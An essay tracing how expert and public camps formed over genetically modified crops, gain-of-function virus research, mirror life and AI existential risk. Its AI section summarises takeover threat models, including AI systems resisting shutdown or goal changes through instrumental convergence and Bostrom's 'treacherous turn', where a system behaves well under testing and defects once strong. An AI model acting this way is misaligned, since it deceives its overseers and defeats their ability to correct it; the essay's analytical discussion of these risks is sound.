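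One argument against modified crops did concern catastrophe. Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and colleagues argued in 2014 that society should not accept even a tiny chance of irreversible global ruin, because repeated small chances add up. If each new crop carried a one-in-1,000 chance, then 1,000 crops would make ruin about 63% likely. The arithmetic is correct, but by the same reasoning, society would have to forbid conventional breeding unless someone could show that its risk was lower. Modified maize barely survives outside a field, and nobody has identified a plausible way for it to ruin the world's ecosystems.

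### Scientists and the public

In 2014 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to about 2,000 American adults and 3,700 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It published the comparison in January 2015.

| | Scientists | Adults | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified food is safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 |
| Human activity is the main cause of climate change | 87% | 50% | 37 |
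| Favour building more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | 20 |

The gap on modified food was the largest of any question in the survey. The comparison with nuclear power is loose, since the nuclear question asked about a policy and the other two asked about facts. The scientists also came from every field, so most were not specialists in food safety. Still, two-thirds of the adults thought that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of modified crops, which suggests that many were unaware the experts had reached a conclusion, rather than that they had rejected it. Dread and unfamiliarity probably added to the gap, because most people have little idea what modification involves.

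Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) asked a representative sample of 501 Americans how well they understood genetically modified food, then gave them a true-or-false quiz on science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed modified food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood it. The team found a similar pattern in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change, where party loyalty may matter more than knowledge.

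Later studies partly confirmed this. Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others (2022) found the same pattern when they combined attitudes on seven issues, including nuclear power and vaccines. Cristina Fonseca and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 2,000 British adults and found that people with strongly negative and strongly positive attitudes to science were both confident they understood it, but only the second group's quiz scores justified it. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain part of the opposition. These surveys can't show whether the overconfidence or the opposition came first, and a quiz on genes and atoms does not measure whether an opponent understands seed patents. In a separate experiment, Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught students the science of modified food for five weeks, and their attitudes became more favourable, though few shoppers would take such a course.

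### Gene editing changes the subject

European worry seems to have faded without following any such course. In 2010, 66% of people in the EU said that genetically modified food worried them. In 2019, when people could pick up to five concerns from a list, only 27% chose it. The change in the question exaggerates the fall, but other worries, such as antibiotics in meat, ranked higher. No swing towards approval came first, as support for modified food fell from 27% in 2005 to 23% in 2010. Many Europeans may have stopped thinking about the issue, which Beauchamp would call a natural death.

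Meanwhile, researchers had developed gene editing, another way to alter plants. It cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair leaves a small change. The plant need not contain any foreign DNA. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, recall that Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the leading method, compared it to a surgical scalpel. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that the rules on modified organisms also covered edited plants. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover edited plants until then.

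The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of these plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, its developer can sell it without the authorisation that older modified crops need. Seed bags must be labelled, but food made from the plants need not be. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes and keeps the existing risk assessments, labels and national bans.

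Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1. The public had argued about these two traits for thirty years, so the lawmakers left most of the old dispute unresolved. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, a critical account for the French watchdog Inf'OGM, quotes a speaker for the right-wing Patriots group, which supported the law. The speaker said the group's members "remain opposed" to older modified organisms but consider edited plants "entirely different". These politicians could change the policy without changing their minds about the original technology. In GMWatch's *Review 606*, opponents likewise note that the industry won looser rules for new techniques but failed to roll back restrictions on existing crops.

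The distinction has a factual basis, because nature or a breeder could produce the same small edit, but the questions of ownership and consent remain. In 2024 the Parliament had voted for food labels and for a ban on patents on edited plants. The final law contains neither, and instead provides for a voluntary code on licensing and a study of the effects of patents. The courts may reopen the matter, because Slovakia, German organic breeders and others have sued the EU (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an organic farmers' association, supports the Slovak case because it thinks the law violates the precautionary principle and people's freedom to choose. ARGE Gentechnik-frei also hopes the case will settle who is liable for damage (*Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung*, 2026).

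### Golden rice in court

In the Philippines the original argument over safety continues. Golden rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Severe vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill a child. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but early plants made too little beta-carotene to help much, and protesters uprooted a Philippine trial in 2013. One research team also harmed its own cause in 2008 by feeding golden rice to Chinese schoolchildren without telling their parents that it was genetically modified. A journal retracted the resulting paper in 2015.

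Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared golden rice as food in 2018, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed it for Filipino farmers. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting. The next year, the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others petitioned the country's Supreme Court to stop both golden rice and a Bt eggplant, and the justices sent the case to a lower court.

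The Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the planting permits on 17 April. It accepted that a comprehensive literature shows modified foods to be safe, but the petitioners had submitted other studies and anecdotes. One doctor testified to more skin disease near Bt maize fields but conceded that this was an impression, not a complete study. The judges concluded from the witnesses' testimony that "no consensus could be reached". They placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to change the status quo, and held that uncertainty and the possibility of serious and irreversible harm together justified a halt.

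A court that hears experts from both sides will usually find that they disagree, even when few scientists share the minority view. The judges' three conditions also left out any harm from going without the rice. Their procedural finding was stronger, and it would have mattered even if everyone had agreed that the rice was safe. The rules required an elected local official on the committee that endorsed a field trial, and the institute added one only after it had the permit.

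Fifty members of the national academy had signed an objection by the end of the month, according to NAST PHL's *More National Scientists, Academicians and Top Scientists*. The court had also frozen applications for all other modified crops, including imports. It lifted that freeze in August 2024 because the other applicants had never had a hearing. The agronomist Teodoro Mendoza, one of the petitioners, supported the change, saying in BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov't motion* that the livestock industry would die without imported maize. The prospect of economic harm could evidently soften a precautionary position when the country already depended on the crop.

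PhilRice appealed, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the halt remained in force. By then farmers were growing modified maize on 741,000 hectares, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). In April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG demanded an immediate suspension. The network argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that corporate seeds could trap farmers in debt. Two non-profit institutes developed this rice, so the objection to corporate seeds applies poorly to it, but the argument about poverty does not depend on who owns the seed.

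Supporters of the crops now hold events for judges. *The Future of Food and Law II* (ISAAA, 2026) describes a two-day event that ISAAA, a pro-biotechnology group, held with the industry association CropLife Philippines in autumn 2026. Members of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals heard talks on the safety of modified crops and visited a seed plant. ISAAA had run a similar workshop with the seed company Bayer in September 2025, while the golden rice appeal was pending. It had also been a party to an earlier lawsuit over the eggplant.

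## Dangerous pathogens and mirror life, 2011 to 2026

The dispute over modified crops mostly set experts against the public. Two later disputes began among biologists, over work that might start a pandemic or worse. They have been arguing since 2011 about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The second dispute was about mirror life, which nobody has yet made, and most of the scientists involved seem to have reached agreement within about a year.

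### The bird flu papers

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, often to find out whether the same change could happen naturally. In the early 2000s H5N1 bird flu killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference that his laboratory had made the virus contagious among ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The US government had paid for the work, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*.

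The government's biosecurity advisers first recommended against publishing the papers, fearing that someone could use the details to make a weapon. In March 2012 they reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It lasted a year, and the government issued new rules a month after it ended, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

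The argument resumed in the summer of 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group, which included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, issued a statement. ZNetwork's *An accident waiting to happen* quotes the statement's warning that accidents with newly created pandemic pathogens "raise grave new concerns". The group wanted such work curtailed until someone had measured the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely under existing rules. Each statement gathered more than 200 signatures, and both groups cited Asilomar as a model for what to do next.

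In October the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also commissioned a study of the risks.

### Once in 800 years or once in 33 billion

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) roughly calculated what such a study might find. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Modeled estimates of the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying these gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year of such work.

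They assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, and estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since their inputs give about 17 million. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They acknowledged that the better flu laboratories might be safer than this, and that a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people.

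Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the calculation left out the precautions his laboratory took. He started from the same records and lowered the estimated risk step by step, concluding that a virus would escape and spread less than once in 33 billion years. The upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is about once in 800 years, so the estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows what accounts for the difference.

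| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections was viral, so count fewer than one | 4 | accident records |
| Count by worker, for a laboratory of ten | 3.4 | accident records |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | studies of ordinary flu vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | treatment studies |
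| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | 100 | assumption drawing on clinical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | one contact at home instead of about 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | ferret experiments |

The first five rows lower the estimated chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000, and the last three lower the estimated chance that it spreads by a factor of about 20,000. The chance of onward spread therefore accounts for more of the gap than the accident rate does, and most of the reduction in spread comes from the two factors of 100. The death toll accounts for none of the gap. Fouchier called the assumed toll unrealistic but gave no figure of his own.

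Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every row. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/2,044, or 0.15%, which is hardly lower than their own figure of 0.2%. Laboratories in several other countries had recorded viral infections. The rate per worker also depends on who is included as a worker. Fouchier's source counted everyone with permission to enter, while records from one American institute counted hours worked and showed about one infection per 100 full-time years, a rate about 700 times higher. Many of the workers in the original records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was partly counting those protections twice.

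Their best objection concerned accidents that nobody notices. Drugs and quarantine work only if the laboratory knows about the exposure. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff had sent dangerous material to other laboratories, believing it was harmless. If one infection in ten goes undetected and Fouchier's other figures are right, the drugs, the reduced shedding and the quarantine all fail together for that tenth, and the interval between escapes falls from 33 billion years to about 7 million. This would be a common-cause failure, like the one at Fukushima. Seven million years is still a long time, though, and Fouchier was right that his laboratory was safer than average.

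They also disagreed about the benefits. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the less the ferret results apply to humans, the less they help experts recognise natural viruses that threaten people, which was the purpose of the experiments. They also pointed out that Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". CDC scientists said they had used findings from such experiments to decide which outbreaks to investigate first. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether this had improved the decisions, because no one had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance.

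Natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a risk of roughly 3% a year. If a laboratory adds a 0.1% annual risk of a pandemic no worse than a natural one, its work must cut the natural risk by a thirtieth to offset the risk it adds. On Fouchier's estimate, almost any benefit would be enough. Both sides had reason to care about the accident rate, but Fouchier had more to lose from a high one, since he declared funding for such research and a related patent.

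### Why no data settled it

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired a firm, Gryphon Scientific, to do the official assessment and asked it to estimate the absolute risk of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the assessment, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) why the firm could estimate only how much riskier some experiments were than others. Human error was the main source of risk. In one scenario, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. Yet the firm found only one set of human error rates measured in biological laboratories and had to take the rest mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no complete record of laboratory accidents and no count of its high-containment laboratories.

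A later paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used a figure from the firm's report, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that such research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Because this figure covers the whole country rather than one laboratory, it implies a somewhat lower risk than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but it is far closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. It doesn't settle the disagreement, because it relies on the same borrowed error rates.

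Better records could have narrowed this disagreement. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed research costing about $5 million a year and a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, like the one American aviation has had since the 1970s. They feared the idea was losing momentum, because the White House guidance of January 2017 had left it out. Institutions also worried that honest reporting would make them look unsafe.

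The NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and added a layer of review, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. The public saw little of the reviewers' work. According to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, the government gave no public notice that it had approved new experiments, and the news came out in January 2019. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) writes that the panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged.

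### Covid and the parties

Until 2020 this was a dispute among specialists, and neither political party had a fixed position on it. A Democratic administration had imposed the funding pause, and President Trump's first administration had lifted it. Then covid appeared in Wuhan, where the virology institute had received American money for work on bat viruses. Trump promoted the idea of a laboratory leak in the spring of 2020, while some prominent scientists dismissed it as a conspiracy theory. "Gain-of-function", a term virologists had never defined precisely, became a political accusation. In Senate hearings in 2021, the Republican Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, of having funded such research at the Wuhan institute, which Fauci denied.

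In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in early 2023, 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats said Covid-19 had probably come from a laboratory leak. Soon afterwards, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists and other specialists, who gave a research accident an average probability of 21%. In 2025 a World Health Organization panel found that most of the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but could not rule out a leak because China had withheld data.

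Whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory matters less to the flu dispute than the anger over it suggests. A leaked virus might have been a natural one that researchers had collected, in which case banning gain-of-function work would not have prevented the leak. A natural origin would be almost no evidence of how often laboratories have accidents. But people could blame someone for a particular leak more easily than for an accident rate, and politicians could take sides on the virus's origin without studying biosafety.

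Specialists came closest to agreeing on a policy in May 2024, when the Biden administration announced broader rules for reviewing risky research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus, objecting mainly to the secrecy of the reviews. Scientists who had warned against impeding virus research were largely optimistic too. Neither side had accepted the other's estimate of the risk. *Reason* reports that the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

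In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a stricter policy within four months. The policy took more than fourteen months to appear. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Earlier rules sent risky proposals to extra review, but the government will now refuse to fund any work with a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or contagious, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must review projects that only might produce one of these outcomes. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately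 funded work, because such a ban would require a new law.

A footnote qualifies the seemingly absolute prohibition by saying that medical benefits "should be weighed" against the potential harm, so much depends on who weighs them. Lipsitch, who has wanted tighter controls for over a decade, thinks officials could apply the prohibition in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would impede the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). About 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, and roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page says the pause will last until the agency sets its own requirements.

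Supporters of the ban often justify it by citing covid. Salgado (2026), in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, calls it "almost certain" that Wuhan scientists manufactured and leaked the virus, which goes well beyond the evidence. The ban closed the funding question by government decision, and a future president could reopen it the same way. Before the ban, the editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* had noted that the controversy of 2012 "was never resolved".

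### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which, like a pair of gloves, are mirror images that cannot replace each other. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In mirror life, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some as possible drugs that the body would break down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

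In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. For the same reason, the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably fail to control it. If such a bacterium found enough food that has no handedness, it might infect people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems with little to stop it. A long technical report set out the evidence and its gaps.

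The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and people who had wanted to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one but stopped after studying the risks. In Think Global Health, two of the authors estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away. According to the journal publisher's release, *Policy Forum* (2024), the authors had at first doubted that the danger was so great. They asked others to scrutinise their findings and said they would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror organisms were safe.

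Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to examine the argument. Few defended making a mirror organism, and discussion turned to which steps toward making one should be off limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, and the US National Academies began a study. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to the first of its seven outcomes.

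Some scientists think a ban is premature. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism remains remote and that fear of one should not stop research on mirror molecules. Nobody has shown how well a mirror bacterium could feed itself in a body or in soil, or how much of the immune system would still respond to it, and making one to find out would create the danger a ban is meant to prevent.

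### Why one group agreed sooner

Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments before the public argument began. A halt threatened existing grants, careers and a line of research that its supporters thought could save lives, and virologists feared that a loosely defined halt would also restrict ordinary vaccine work. Scientists lost almost nothing by giving up mirror organisms, because no laboratory had one and chemists could still make mirror drugs without them.

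When a precaution requires so little sacrifice, people can support it while disagreeing widely about the risk. Nobody seems to have surveyed biologists' estimates of the risk before and after the warning, so their quick agreement is weak evidence that their beliefs converged. The scientists who wrote the warning changed their minds, which is better evidence of persuasion, but they were a small group who had chosen to study the problem together.

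It probably helped that some of the critics came from inside the field. Adamala worked on synthetic cells herself, so opponents could not accuse her of misunderstanding them or of wanting to shut down somebody else's work. Lipsitch, by contrast, studies how epidemics spread, and although a few virologists joined the Cambridge Working Group, the best-known makers of the ferret viruses were on the other side. Having insiders among the critics is not enough to settle a dispute, though. Several of the scientists who called for the recombinant DNA moratorium in 1974 were soon arguing about when to lift it.

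The agreement on mirror life has not yet faced a comparable test. It is weakest on mirror molecules and the machinery for making them, where restrictions could stop research that laboratories are already doing.

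## AI risk, 2000 to 2025: how the camps formed

People began arguing about superintelligent AI before anyone had made it, as they did with mirror life. Such a system would outperform people at nearly every mental task. By 2025, several of the world's richest companies were trying to build one, which was not true of mirror life.

### The fear of losing control

The central fear is that people will build a system more capable than themselves and then be unable to correct it or switch it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. It is hard to state exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his wish turned his food to gold, so a system may pursue a slightly different goal. Almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running, gather resources and prevent anyone from changing the goal, a tendency called instrumental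 convergence. A system that is good at AI research might also improve itself until it was far more capable than its makers. It would then have both a reason to resist being shut down and the ability to succeed. Critics dispute every step, including the assumption that such a system would pursue goals at all. People could also cause a catastrophe by using AI to design weapons such as new pathogens, even if the system had no goals of its own.

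These worries are almost as old as computers. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines would design better machines in an "explosion" that could lead to utopia or to human extermination. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the singularity concept to Good's better-known 1965 paper. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll, published in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover", about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

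AI then disappointed its supporters for decades, and by 2000 the warnings came mostly from outside the field. That year Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a widely read essay in *Wired* about the dangers of robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Also in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who became the best-known member of the precautionary camp, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He started out as an accelerationist who wanted to bring superintelligence about sooner, but within a few years he decided that it would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe.

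### From the 2009 panel to the Asilomar principles

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society of AI researchers, convened a panel of leading scientists to consider fears about AI. The panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described its members as "overall skeptical" of the radical predictions, including a large-scale loss of control. Some members suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. The report gave hardly any of the reasoning behind the panel's skepticism.

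The panel met at Asilomar partly to recall the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. But the chairs stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI researchers were openly disappointed by their own progress. The panel did want more research on checking how complex systems behave, and on the danger that criminals or hostile governments would use AI in malware. Eric Horvitz recalled in AI100 (2016), a memo on a long-term study programme, thinking that one such study could not easily cover all these questions.

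The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much larger audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system can be extremely intelligent and still have a worthless goal. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. If a safe system and a dangerous one would both pass a test, a pass should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. But someone who finds such deception far-fetched will take the same result as reassuring.

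Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, gave a different reason for the field's change of mood. In his undated slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view within about five years, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. This is one participant's account, but the order of events supports it. The panel had already considered and rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, and neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, two years before Bostrom's book. Selman added that researchers still did not agree on what to do. They could not copy the biologists' containment rules, because techniques that might go into an autonomous weapon were also useful in ordinary products.

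In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, brought academics and industry researchers together in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants. The institute's second meeting, at Asilomar in January 2017, produced 23 principles. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of participants supported it, which favoured general wording, such as a warning against strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. The support for both documents shows that the subject had become respectable, but not that researchers agreed about the risk.

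### What the surveys of researchers found

Surveys give a better idea of what researchers believed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports another from 2023, which covered six conferences and journals, and compares it with one from 2022. Each survey, like Müller and Bostrom's, asked how likely the long-run result was to be "extremely bad" if machines could do most or all human work.

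| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | mean 18% |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | median 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | median 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | median 5%, mean 9% |

The 2012–13 figure is high largely because of who was asked. About two-thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these groups averaged 18% and 24%. Members of a Greek AI association averaged 6%, and a group of highly cited AI authors averaged 8%. Without the conference groups, the overall average would have been about 7%.

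OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, and the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task shifted from 2060 to 2047. But the median probability they gave to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment stayed at 5%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points in both surveys, so by this measure researchers had not converged, although only 149 people answered the question in 2022. On the broader question in the table, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

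The exact percentages are not very reliable. In 2023, a separate random group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment through a failure to control AI. That is twice the median for extinction or disempowerment by AI from any cause, which should be at least as high because it includes failures of control.

Researchers were also divided about policy. Asked in 2023 what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 48% in 2016. As with mirror life, people agreed more easily on a precaution that threatened almost nobody's work.

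### The accelerationists

In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in technology, argued that AI has no reason to kill anyone, because it is code that people write and run, and evolution has not given it a drive to survive. He asked those who feared extinction to propose a testable hypothesis. He thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate AI. That October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he argued that technology is the main source of lasting growth, that growth has lifted billions of people out of poverty, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He also blamed the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power.

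About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in 20, delaying it by a year would lead to 3 million more deaths. But extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so even counting only those now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The accelerationist case therefore depends on the risk being tiny or on a delay doing almost nothing to reduce it. Andreessen's claim that AI has no drives supports the first condition, and his warning about China supports the second.

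The online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022. *Forbes* later identified its best-known pseudonymous founder as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The founders held that physics favours the growth of ever more intelligent systems that use ever more energy, and that people should help this along. They also argued that spreading AI widely is safer than letting a few companies or governments control it. The second argument is much stronger, since a physical tendency is not good simply because it exists. The founders also professed no special loyalty to biological life, so their values differed from those of Andreessen, who wanted AI to serve people.

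Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant of effective accelerationism called d/acc in November 2023. He wanted to speed up the development of defensive technologies, such as vaccines and secure software. Buterin put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, higher than the median researcher's estimate, but still called himself a techno-optimist.

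### The precautionary camp

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4. It argued that developers should build such systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter cited earlier restraint over human cloning and gain-of-function research as evidence that a halt was possible.

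No major laboratory paused. Musk signed the letter and founded the AI company xAI the same year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that he has justified taking part in the race by saying it would happen without him. If every developer reasons this way, all may continue even though each would prefer a general halt.

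Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought six months was far too little. He and Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky helped found, made their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs look right, without understanding the result. Training can therefore produce drives that nobody intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar, a source of calories, and they invented sweeteners without any. They also argue that developers can learn from failures while a system is weak, but get no second attempt once it is strong enough to defeat them. The book calls for a treaty to put large collections of AI chips under international supervision, enforced by military action as a last resort.

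*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event about the book at which the physicist Greg Kestin objected that language models learn from human writing and might therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would. That weakens the comparison with evolution, though a system can understand what people value without caring about it. If the objection only lowers the probability of disaster, the book's title would be too confident, but much of the case for a treaty would survive.

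In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. People who wanted a halt still differed widely over the risk. Bengio had put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, while Yudkowsky thought it was nearly certain.

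### Moderates with opposite beliefs

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies continued to build more powerful systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he co-founded the company later that year.

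These executives argued that someone would build advanced AI anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. Anthropic added that researchers can study the dangers of powerful models only if they have access to such models. OpenAI argued that releasing systems gradually gives society time to adapt. In 2023 Anthropic also promised to stop training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A company that profits from building AI has a reason to believe these arguments. They could still be right, but they depend on safety work outpacing a race that each new model intensifies.

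The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a moderate policy from the opposite belief. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compared AI with electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories had to reorganise around it. They argued that a laboratory may invent a method quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories will adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguished intelligence from power, arguing that a system can cause a catastrophe only if it has the means to act, and that people can limit those means with audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They wanted governments to make society more resilient, and feared that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

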